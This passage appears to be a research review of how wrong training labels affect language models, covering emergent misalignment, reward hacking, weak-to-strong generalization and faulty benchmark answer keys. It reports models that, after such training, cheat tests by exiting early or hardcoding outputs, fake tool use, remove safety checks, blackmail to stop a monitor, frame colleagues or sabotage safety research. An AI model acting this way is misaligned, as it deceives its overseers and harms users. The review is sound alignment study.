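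In the repeat, the researchers trained seven copies of GPT-4.1 on each control dataset and asked them eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. Misalignment was again near zero. But when the researchers put each question inside a classroom request similar to the training data, the models trained on requested insecure code gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while those trained on secure code stayed near zero. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect, at 0.3%. A benign purpose therefore prevents most of the misalignment but can leave some that appears in contexts resembling the training data.

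### Correct and incorrect advice

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested whether ordinary wrong answers have the same effect as insecure code. The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each question, GPT-4o also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers.

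The misalignment test used 44 prompts, mostly on subjects outside the training domain. A grader counted a response as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts, so a factual mistake alone did not count. However, about 23% of the prompts concerned health, so the test partly overlapped with the training domain of models trained on health advice.

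Models became broadly misaligned after training on any of the sets of wrong answers, but not after training on any set of correct answers. When asked for ways to get money fast, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. Part of that difference may come from the grading, because models trained on obviously wrong answers gave more absurd responses, which the grader classed as incoherent rather than misaligned.

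The effect can be large. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that 26.8% of responses to out-of-domain prompts were misaligned after training on bad medical advice, 34.5% after bad financial advice and 27.3% after bad sports advice.

When a model is instructed to give wrong answers, those answers may contain other traces of the instruction, which a model fine-tuned on them could learn. To rule this out, Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a reasoning model, on health, legal and car questions and on code. One grader rewarded inaccurate responses and another rewarded accurate ones. Misalignment grew as the model trained with the grader that rewarded inaccuracy. That grader gave each response only a numerical score, so the harmful behaviour must have come from what the model could already do. This experiment is the closest to training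 with a faulty verifier, although few real verifiers reward wrong answers so consistently.

### How much wrong data it takes

Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and incorrect examples, keeping the total at 6,000 examples. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but for code it did not appear until 75% of the examples were insecure. They caution that these are not safe limits, since deliberate data poisoning can work with much smaller shares of bad data.

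Dubiński and colleagues found that ordinary questions can fail to reveal the effect at all. They trained models on a mix of insecure code and helpful answers to everyday requests, then asked the eight questions with and without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

| Model | Insecure code in training | Ordinary questions | Python-string format |
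|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Some misalignment appeared in the Python format even with 5% insecure code. The low rates on ordinary questions may differ from OpenAI's result at 75% because OpenAI diluted its insecure code with secure code rather than everyday answers. Training on everyday answers teaches a model how to respond to everyday questions, so it can learn to limit its misbehaviour to prompts that look like coding tasks.

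A second experiment used systematic errors. The researchers generated 3,000 fish recipes, each with a poisonous ingredient, and 3,000 safe recipes for other dishes, then mixed them in different proportions. When fish recipes made up 20% of the training data, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but it gave them 1.4% to 8.7% of the time on three questions reworded to mention fishing, seafood or the maritime industry. If errors cluster in one subject, a low overall error rate is therefore weak evidence that the model will behave well.

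Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned.

Mistakes that people make while trying to answer well seem much less dangerous than answers written to be wrong. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on naturally occurring poor answers to mathematics questions and on vulnerable functions from public code. Some of these models scored as misaligned, but so did models trained on good human data, and misalignment scores rose with incoherence. Once the researchers excluded models that were too incoherent, misalignment was below 1% for every human dataset. They do not rule out a real effect from more clearly malicious human data.

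### Rewarding a model for cheating

A model can also learn to cheat if a faulty verifier gives full reward to solutions that get round its checks, which is called reward hacking. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported training models by reinforcement learning on coding tasks where this was possible. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models went on to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety research. When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, the models still cheated but did not become broadly misaligned.

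Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They took 103 programming problems and made the test cases wrong, so that an honest solution would fail. The model could still pass by stopping the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected outputs into the code. The prompt hinted at these tricks. In the control runs, the researchers closed the loopholes.

The misalignment score averages ten measures. Eight come from simulated conversations, one tests whether the model will use blackmail to stop a monitoring system, and one tests whether it will frame a colleague for a violation to expand its own role. Models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 across five runs, clearly higher than models that did not learn to cheat. When the training prompt included the words "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", models that cheated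 scored about the same as those that never did.

Teaching the same idea beforehand did not work. Jose and Stastny first trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Its output was then more favourable to cheating, even under challenge, but after learning to cheat it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than without the documents. A model's output about cheating is evidently a poor guide to how learning to cheat will affect it.

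Other teams have found weaker effects. OpenAI's cheating models, one based on GPT-4o and one from the o3-mini family, scored 0% on the 44-prompt measure, but they did become more likely to pretend to have used tools they lacked and to remove safety checks that slowed a task down. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), a replication by the UK AI Security Institute, found low misalignment rates on every test except the one about framing a colleague. Contrary to Anthropic's result, a prompt that asked the model to cheat gave the highest average misalignment rate, but Golechha and colleagues say the low rates and wide error bars make this hard to interpret.

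Inoculation may also hide misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on insecure code under a prompt calling them evil behaved well by default, but that the prompt "You write insecure code" brought some misalignment back. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, under a prompt stating that the model answers trivia wrongly and handles everything else truthfully. When they restored that prompt at test time, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to about 12% of unrelated questions if it had written the wrong training answers itself, and about 22% if another model had written them.

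### What wrong answers suggest about the speaker

The leading explanation is that a model has to learn during pretraining to represent what sort of speaker is producing a text, because it must predict text by many kinds of people. Wrong answers are evidence about that speaker, so fine-tuning on them may strengthen a character who also does other harmful things.

Suppose a model gives 99% of its weight to an honest expert, 0.9% to a careless adviser and 0.1% to a malicious one, who give harmful advice 1%, 20% and 90% of the time, respectively. After three harmful answers, by Bayes' rule, the malicious adviser has 91% of the weight and the careless one has 9%. If the user had requested flawed examples for a class, an honest expert would have supplied them too, so the same answers would be weak evidence of who was speaking, which matches the original control.

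Fine-tuning does not literally carry out this calculation, and the example does not fit one of OpenAI's results. OpenAI found misalignment when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but with three in four answers correct, the careless adviser would soon become the best explanation. To explain this result, the account would need a malicious speaker who mixes harmful answers with good ones.

Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that researchers can strengthen or weaken. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in web text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activity rose even when only 5% of the training data was bad,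 a level at which the 44 prompts revealed no problem. Some of the reasoning models trained to give wrong answers also referred to a "bad boy persona" in their chains of thought.

The simpler explanation that the model only learned to be inaccurate does not account for advice to rob a bank, though it would account for false statements about history after training on false statements about cars. A model can also become more malicious without becoming less accurate. The model trained on poisoned fish recipes scored as well as the original on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and strengthening the toxic-persona feature produced more illegal recommendations without more factual errors.

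The effect also depends on whether the model appears to be the speaker. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) put eight examples of risky financial advice into a prompt, without any training. Of the scored responses to later questions, 32.4% were misaligned when the examples appeared as the assistant's earlier answers, compared with 0.7% when the same content appeared as documents. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference in training in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Human-written texts about villains did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but synthetic questions and answers based on the same content did.

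Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model takes on an evil character. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each test prompt lay from the training data in the model's internal representations. After fine-tuning, closer prompts drew more harmful responses, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only instructed to act evil did not show this pattern. Changing the format of the training data from advice to code, or the reverse, while keeping its content, lowered misalignment by 52.5% on average.

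The correlation probably looks stronger than it would for single prompts, because Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 and reported each model's best layer. But their results, together with the fish recipes, are evidence against a complete change of character. They fit a more limited version of the speaker account, in which the model learns a harmful role and is more likely to adopt it when a prompt more closely resembles the training data.

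### Weak and brittle effects

Domingues and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, fine-tuning eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They tested for eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and removed test items from the training domain. For each behaviour, they calculated

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

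so a rise from 50% to 60% counts as 0.2. Twelve of the datasets had a matched control with the same prompts and good answers, and the controls showed almost no shift. The table gives four of the eight models.

| Model | Average shift | Change in capability (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 |

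Ministral's shift may partly reflect lost ability, as in the simpler account, but Llama's is unlikely to. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed on any behaviour. Domingues and colleagues suggest that their training method, which adjusts a small set of added parameters, reached less of this model's unusual architecture. Its resistance may therefore be due more to the method than to the model. Each combination also had only one training run.

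Averaged over the eight models, neither training on insecure code nor training on one set of misaligned mathematics answers produced misaligned answers to the eight original questions. But the code data shifted measured discrimination by 0.18, and the mathematics data shifted measured deception by 0.31. A replication's success can therefore depend on which behaviours it measures.

Evidence that the effect is easy to reverse also depends on the set-up. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all measured misalignment from a model trained on insecure code with 35 steps of training on good code or good health advice. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, at first found a similar result in Qwen2.5-14B. About 40 examples of safe financial advice restored good behaviour, and renewed training on risky advice did not undo the recovery. They then noticed that the safe answers were much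 longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and training on risky advice could make the model misaligned again.

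## Whether a stronger model learns the truth or its supervisor's mistakes

Models can learn errors from their labels, but researchers disagree about whether a more capable model will learn the truth despite its supervisor's mistakes or reproduce those mistakes more exactly.

### The argument from predictable errors

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that a stronger model would imitate its supervisor's mistakes more closely. The essay was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. He starts from the claim that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a LessWrong dialogue about this passage, gives the example of a day at a theme park. Queues may take up 95% of the day but only about 30% of a visitor's memory of it, so people who rate the day afterwards will tend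 to overrate it.

The next premise is that a capable model can predict such errors. This seems a modest assumption, since visitors forgetting the queues is a simpler pattern than much of what language models already learn from text.

The argument also depends on training rewarding a match with the label, whether or not the label is true. Take the raters from an earlier example, who choose wrongly in 60% of pairs where the worse response is longer and in 10% of the rest. The first kind makes up 20% of all pairs. A model that always picks the better response matches 80% of their labels. A model that picks the better response except when the worse one is longer matches

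0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 84%

Training therefore favours the second model, even though it is wrong on 20% of all pairs. If the raters instead made random errors on 20% of pairs, no model could match more labels than one that is always right.

From these premises, Yudkowsky concludes that the best predictor of human ratings will also predict the errors in them. He adds that a system that perfectly learned and perfectly maximised those ratings would kill the people who gave them. Biased labels alone don't establish this second claim. One participant in the LessWrong dialogue asks why a reward that is slightly off in a predictable direction should be catastrophic. The other replies that a reward that is roughly right everywhere would be fine, but that human ratings are wildly wrong in some situations. Strong optimisation would then steer the system towards those situations.

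Whether a model learns the errors at all is a separate question that experiments can address. *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* presents the disagreement as a fictional debate between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist argues that raters' mistakes push a model towards modelling the process that assigns the reward, and away from the intended goal. The optimist finds this philosophically plausible but replies that neural networks can learn from data in which wrong labels vastly outnumber correct ones.

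### Many random labels for each correct one

That reply draws on *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), in which Rolnick, Veit and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, after adding 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. The best network still classified 91% of test digits correctly.

A random label is right one time in ten. If each correct label comes with 100 random ones, the correct digit gets about 11 of the 101 labels and each wrong digit gets about 10. Enough data reveals this small lead. To reach 90% accuracy, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with 10 random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with 50. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that with unlimited data, certain networks tolerate any random error rate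 below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of possible labels. This limit is 90% for ten digits but only 50% for a choice between two responses.

Rolnick and colleagues also skewed the wrong labels towards particular digits, such as those most easily confused with the correct one. Accuracy barely changed until the most common wrong label was almost as common as the correct one. But the chance of each wrong label depended only on the correct digit, not the image, so this error was class-dependent and not systematic.

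If raters instead labelled most 1s that have a long upstroke as 7s, a network could learn the same mistake, because the upstroke is visible in the image. The MNIST results are strong evidence that networks tolerate random errors, but they do not test Yudkowsky's claim, which concerns cases where the most common label is wrong.

### Is the truth easier to learn?

A pretrained model may already represent the truth better than it represents its supervisor's errors. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) shows how this can work in a simplified setting. The model learns the easy features of a task from its supervisor and gets the harder ones, which the supervisor cannot capture, from its own pretraining.

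Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training itself favours the truth. He trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, the errors were random. In another, they all followed a single false rule for each type of problem. He then measured

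share = P(correct solution) / (P(correct solution) + P(all possible wrong solutions))

A model that merely reproduces the frequencies in its training data has a share of 50%.

| Parameters | Share against random errors | Share against one false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The largest of these models slightly preferred the truth to random errors. The smaller ones scored below 50% partly because they gave probability to wrong solutions that never appeared in training. No model preferred the truth to the false rule. Scores in that column are slightly below 50% mostly because the false solutions were shorter.

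Many experiments compare the correct answer with only one wrong answer, which makes models look more truthful than they are. Random errors take many forms, so each wrong solution gets only a small share of the probability, and the correct one can be more likely than any single wrong one even if the model has no overall preference for truth. In these one-to-one comparisons, the 86-million-parameter model preferred the correct solution 87.4% of the time.

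Krestnikov also tested models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, keeping the set of possible wrong solutions the same and changing only how the training data picked one for each problem. When the model could learn which wrong solution went with which problem, the correct share fell from about 55% to about 43%. Not every consistent error had this effect. A false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution left the correct share at 55.6%, for reasons Krestnikov could not identify. He also designed two experiments to test whether models prefer the truth because it is easier to compress, but both measured something else, so he treats compression as the motivation for the work and not as a finding. These models had no prior knowledge, so the results are weak evidence about how a large pretrained model would learn from a few thousand faulty labels.

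### Weak supervisors and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied that case at OpenAI. They wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a small model as a stand-in for the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. They also trained the larger model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling for its performance. Their main measure was

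share of the gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

In an image-recognition test, for example, the supervisor was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2% and the ceiling model 74.9%. The student recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between the supervisor and the ceiling model, or about 42%. EleutherAI, an open research group, points out that a student that imitated its supervisor perfectly would recover none of that gap.

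The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, and students nearly always outperformed their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when supervised by a GPT-2-level model. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when the supervisor was only slightly weaker, but almost nothing under the weakest supervisors. On the preference data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, the task closest to ordinary alignment training, they recovered only about 10%.

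The students also learned some of their supervisors' errors. Many agreed with their supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, which means they agreed with some of its mistakes. But larger students agreed with those mistakes less often than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them. This is the best evidence against the claim that more capable models imitate their supervisors more closely.

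Burns and colleagues caution that future models may imitate their supervisors' errors more than the students in their experiments did. Those students had not been pretrained to predict the mistakes of small models, whereas future models will have learned from vast amounts of human writing and may be very good at predicting human mistakes. Lower agreement with a supervisor's errors also does not necessarily mean that larger models are less inclined to imitate, because they make fewer mistakes of any kind.

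One method reduced the imitation. The researchers added a term to the training loss that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels:

(1 − α) · loss against the supervisor's labels + α · loss against the student's own firm predictions

α rose to as much as 0.75. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, the median share of the gap recovered on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method assumes a small number of possible answers in known proportions, so it is not easy to apply to open-ended responses.

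### How many errors came from the supervisor?

In the LessWrong comments on the fictional debate, one reader used the charts in the OpenAI paper to argue that imitation was already the main problem. The reader estimated that the supervisor was right on 60% of the questions in the language tasks. The student agreed with it on about 90% of those questions and on about 70% of the questions it got wrong. The student's error rate would then be

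0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 70% = 6% + 28% = 34%

The reader attributed the 28 points to learned supervisor errors. But the tasks had only two answers, so any mistake the student made on a question the supervisor got wrong counts as agreement with the supervisor. As another commenter objected, some of those questions were probably so hard that the student would have missed them anyway.

The paper's other results allow a rough correction. If a student with 66% accuracy had recovered 25% of the gap, the ceiling would be about 84%, close to the 82% that Burns and colleagues report for training on correct labels in a subset of the tasks. The ceiling model would be wrong on 16% of questions, and the faulty labels would have lowered the student's overall accuracy by 18 points.

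The number of the 28 points that came from imitation depends on where the ceiling model's own mistakes fall. Imitation accounts for about 12 points if those mistakes all fall on questions the supervisor also missed, and about 22 if they are spread evenly over all questions. These figures are approximate because they combine readings from charts with medians for models of different sizes. The estimate of 28 points is too high, but even 12 points would be more than a third of the student's errors.

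### Equal accuracy, different errors

Burns and colleagues compared random and systematic errors on a set of science questions. They built supervisors that used only some of the student's internal features, so that the student could reproduce their errors. The student was barely more accurate than these supervisors. When the researchers replaced the supervisors' labels with randomly corrupted labels of the same accuracy, the student was much more accurate than its labels.

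They then added random errors to the labels of one of the supervisors that the student could imitate. The student's accuracy came close to the supervisor's original accuracy. It had filtered out the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

In the most extreme test, the researchers added a sentence to every prompt stating whether the supervisor thought the answer was correct, so the model could imitate the supervisor just by copying that opinion. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%, and the confidence term raised it only to 4.6%. Prompts in few datasets would reveal the label so openly, but real prompts often contain the user's opinion, which helps predict the labels when raters favour agreement.

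These results support a conditional version of Yudkowsky's argument. A student tends to learn its supervisor's errors when they are easy to predict from the prompt or response, but a more capable student does not always imitate its supervisor more closely.

### Stopping early

If a student learns the task before it learns the errors, stopping early could help. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) recommends this on theoretical grounds, because excessive training overfits the student to the weak labels. In experiments, Burns and colleagues found that when the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the training data once. Stopping at the peak would have recovered about 5 more points of the gap on reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks.

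But finding the best point to stop training required correct labels. On the language tasks, stopping when the student best matched the supervisor's labels recovered about 10 points less. With random errors, accuracy often kept improving throughout training, so there was little reason to stop early. When all the errors were on the longest prompts, the student learned them much faster than it learned a weak model's natural errors. Early stopping therefore has the least time to work when the errors are simplest.

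### Which errors a student inherits

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a precise account for a simplified student, one that is linear and measured by squared error. Let A be the error that the student would make even with correct labels. Divide the supervisor's error into C, the part that the student can represent, and D, the part that it cannot. Then

supervisor's error = C + D

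student's error = A + C

The student improves on its supervisor by D − A. In one example, two sets of supervisors have the same average error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with the first set and 6 with the second, because the student can represent more of the second set's errors.

The formula shows why there can be evidence for both sides of the dispute. A more capable student can represent more of the truth, which lowers A, but it can also represent more of the supervisor's error, which moves error from D to C. A student that could represent everything would have A = 0 and D = 0, and would copy its supervisor exactly. Real students are far from this limit because they train on limited data and start from pretrained knowledge. The theory also does not cover ordinary fine-tuning of a whole network, which is not linear.

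### Starting from cases people can label reliably

Developers could avoid rewarding many supervisor errors by training only on cases easy enough to label correctly and relying on the model to generalise to harder ones. But on easy cases, the true answer is also the answer a rater would give, so the model cannot learn from these labels which of the two to give when they differ on harder cases.

The early evidence is mixed even without that problem. Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles with correct solutions. The models improved on somewhat harder puzzles, often up to a difficulty rating of 1,500 or more, but on puzzles rated above 2,000 they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. On language tasks, large models trained on easy examples often did well, though including harder examples generally helped.

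When nobody knows which labels are reliable, a program has to choose them. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of labels about which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but no longer helped once accuracy reached 70% to 80%. Later methods use other signals:

- *Trust Functions* (2026) uses a model's internal activations to learn which labels to trust. It cites evidence that confidently wrong labels do severe harm when the test cases differ from the training data, and a filter based on the supervisor's confidence would keep exactly those labels.
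- *DC-W2S* (2026) selects a subset of noisy labels to train a reward model that grades individual steps of biological reasoning.
- *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) considers supervisors with systematic biases, such as medical labels skewed towards certain groups of patients. It proposes training the student again on the examples about which the student itself is most confident.

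None of these signals measures truth directly, and a student that has already learned a bias may be confident in it. Li and Cai prove that unlabelled data cannot, in general, show whether a supervisor will help or harm the student. They construct two situations in which the inputs and each supervisor's answers are the same, but a supervisor that helps the student in one harms it in the other.

A small number of correct labels can distinguish such cases. In their model with k supervisors, the number of correct labels needed to decide how much weight to give each supervisor depends on at most k − 1 unknown quantities, however complex the student is. An experiment by Burns and colleagues also suggests that correct labels can recover knowledge that faulty ones obscure. A simple classifier trained with correct labels on the original student's internal activations was 72% accurate. After the student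 had trained on the weak supervisor's labels, the same kind of classifier was 78% accurate, noticeably more accurate than the student's own answers.

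## How label errors distort evaluation

In the weak-to-strong experiments, researchers could measure how much of the truth the student model had learned because they tested it on correct labels. The answer keys of ordinary tests, like training labels, can contain mistakes, and a model that makes the same mistakes as the key gets credit for them.

### The score that a faulty key produces

Suppose that a share e of a test's reference answers are wrong. Let a be a model's accuracy on the correctly keyed questions, and let m be the share of wrongly keyed questions on which it gives the key's wrong answer. Its measured score is

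(1 − e) · a + e · m

Random errors in the answer key mostly shrink the gaps between models' scores. On a test with four options per question, a model with accuracy a whose mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options will match a randomly chosen wrong key with probability (1 − a)/3. If 5% of the keys are wrong, a model with 98% accuracy scores 93.1% and one with 95% accuracy scores 90.3%. The lead shrinks from 3 points to 2.8, but the order stays the same.

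Errors that only some models share can reverse the order. Suppose the stronger model never gives the wrong key's answer, while the weaker one does so nine times in ten:

| Model | Accuracy on correctly keyed questions | Wrong keys matched | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 98% | 0% | 93.1% |
| Weaker | 95% | 90% | 94.8% |

The real gap is wider than it appears in the first column. A model that matches nine in ten wrong keys is wrong on at least nine in ten of those questions, so the weaker model's true accuracy on the whole test is at most 90.8%. If the stronger model is right 98% of the time throughout the test, its true lead of about 7 points is measured as a deficit of 1.7 points.

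The weaker model comes out ahead whenever

e · (m_weaker − m_stronger) > (1 − e) · (a_stronger − a_weaker)

If 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, a weaker model can overcome a three-point lead only by matching the wrong answers more often than the stronger model does, by more than 57 percentage points. To overcome a one-point lead, it needs a difference of more than 19 points. The same key therefore ranks the best models less reliably as their accuracies converge. A model that answers every question correctly scores only 1 − e, where e is the fraction of the key that is wrong, so any higher score depends on matching wrong answers.

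### Errors in published tests

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, made the first systematic count of label errors across ten standard image, text and audio datasets. A program flagged suspicious labels, and five crowd workers checked each flagged example, or each of a sample of them in the two largest datasets. About half of the flagged labels they checked were wrong. The researchers estimated that an average of 3.3% of labels were wrong, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10% for a collection of sketches. These are minimum figures because nobody rechecked the labels the program didn't flag.

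Correcting the errors did not change model rankings on the two image datasets that Northcutt and colleagues studied further. On the mislabelled images alone, however, larger networks matched the original wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected labels less often. When the researchers raised the share of mislabelled images in ImageNet by 6%, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels. In the weak-to-strong experiments, by contrast, larger students copied fewer mistakes. The image networks had probably learned from training labels with the same kinds of error as the test labels.

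Language-model tests have similar problems. MMLU is a widely used multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and MMLU-Redux is a version with corrected answers and fewer ambiguous questions. In *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), ten models averaged 79% on MMLU and 81% on MMLU-Redux. These averages don't show whether the models' ranking changed, but *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* cites work by Gema and colleagues in which MMLU's errors were large enough to shift rankings.

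A revision can also introduce errors. MMLU-Pro made MMLU harder by adding options that language models wrote and that were meant to be wrong, and average accuracy fell to 63%. But part of the added difficulty comes from marking correct answers wrong. The share of questions that Balepur and colleagues flagged for having more than one correct option rose from 10% to 22%. For example, one question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles, and the answer key accepts "zero" but not the model-written option "does not change".

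To see whether such flaws affect rankings, Balepur and colleagues used language models to check questions from twelve benchmarks against 19 rules that educators use for writing exams. They then ranked ten models with and without the questions that broke at least two rules. The four leading models changed places:

| Model | All questions | Without flagged questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.8% (1st) | 95.8% (2nd) |
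| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 87.4% (2nd) | 93.7% (4th) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.5% (3rd) | 96.1% (1st) |
| GPT-5 Mini | 85.8% (4th) | 95.3% (3rd) |

Across all ten models, the rank correlation with the original order was 0.927. Removing the same number of questions at random gave 0.986, so chance does not explain the whole shift. Removing questions that appeared online, or that models could guess from the options alone, changed no ranks. Most of the writing flaws are not wrong answer keys, since the rules also cover vague wording and implausible options. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most reliable checker of writing flaws overall, so its rise to first place may partly reflect how it judges question clarity.

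Some labelling errors have little effect on evaluation. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) introduces BenchHub, a collection of questions from 54 benchmarks that a model has sorted by subject. Its developers deliberately put some questions in the wrong category and ranked 15 open models again. Errors in up to 1.5% of categories made almost no difference to the ranking. In a separate test with 30% errors, the rank correlation with the original order still averaged about 0.96, whether the errors were random or resembled the categorising model's usual mistakes. A question in the wrong category keeps its correct answer, so a model can't score higher by making the same mistake. The result therefore doesn't show that errors in answer keys are harmless.

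### Coding tests that reject correct programs

For programming tasks, a set of tests serves as the answer key. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 repairs to open-source Python projects, which OpenAI selected in 2024 after three engineers had reviewed each candidate. But OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to faulty tests and to models having already seen the solutions.

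The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. One set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, a name that the task description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails.
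- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that the description left out.
- In 5.1%, the engineers found other problems.

Faulty tests are likely to be concentrated among the tasks that a strong model fails, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%. If no model could pass those, the highest possible score would be about 84%, not far above the 80.9% that models had reached.

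But a model can pass a faulty test if it remembers the official solution. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original repair or specific wording from at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model recalled the parameter from the software's release notes in its chain of thought. Memorisation raises m in the score formula, so further progress near the ceiling can reflect exposure to the benchmark rather than better programming.

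OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 tasks broken, while a separate group of engineers counted 249.

For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests let incomplete repairs pass. Another 25% or so had overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading descriptions. If all the tasks in this second group had been impossible, no model could have scored above about 75%, yet the best score was 80.3%. Models evidently pass some of them, but the score alone does not show whether they guess the hidden requirement, infer it from nearby code or remember it.

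### When a test repeats the training errors

A test is least useful when its labels contain the same mistakes as the training data. If 25% of the labels in both are wrong in a predictable way, a model that learns to reproduce the labels perfectly, errors included, scores 100%, while one that is always right scores 75%. Random errors would be easier to notice, because no model could predict them and every score would stay well below 100%.

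In *The Achilles' Heel of AI*, Cook and Klawa (2025) put the same artificial errors into the training and validation sets for an image-recognition model, and the validation scores still looked good when up to 25% of the labels were wrong. This result matches the arithmetic, but it is a weak measurement because Cook and Klawa name neither the dataset nor the model and give no figure for true accuracy. Klawa also works for a data-labelling company, which has an interest in the conclusion that label quality matters.

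Training and test data for language models can share label errors without anyone planning it. Developers commonly split one preference dataset into training and test portions, so the same raters label both. They also build new tests from old ones. JudgeBench, a test for model judges, takes the answers to its knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro, which is based on MMLU. An error at any stage can pass into later tests and into training data built from the same sources.

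### Finding wrong keys in models' answers

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) look for such errors in the pattern of models' answers. When a question is keyed correctly, stronger models match the key more often. If the key to the train question were wrongly listed as three and a half hours, weak models that get the subtraction wrong would sometimes match it, while strong models would not.

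Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, puts this into a formula. The chance that a model with ability θ matches the key is

c + (d − c) · σ(s · (θ − b))

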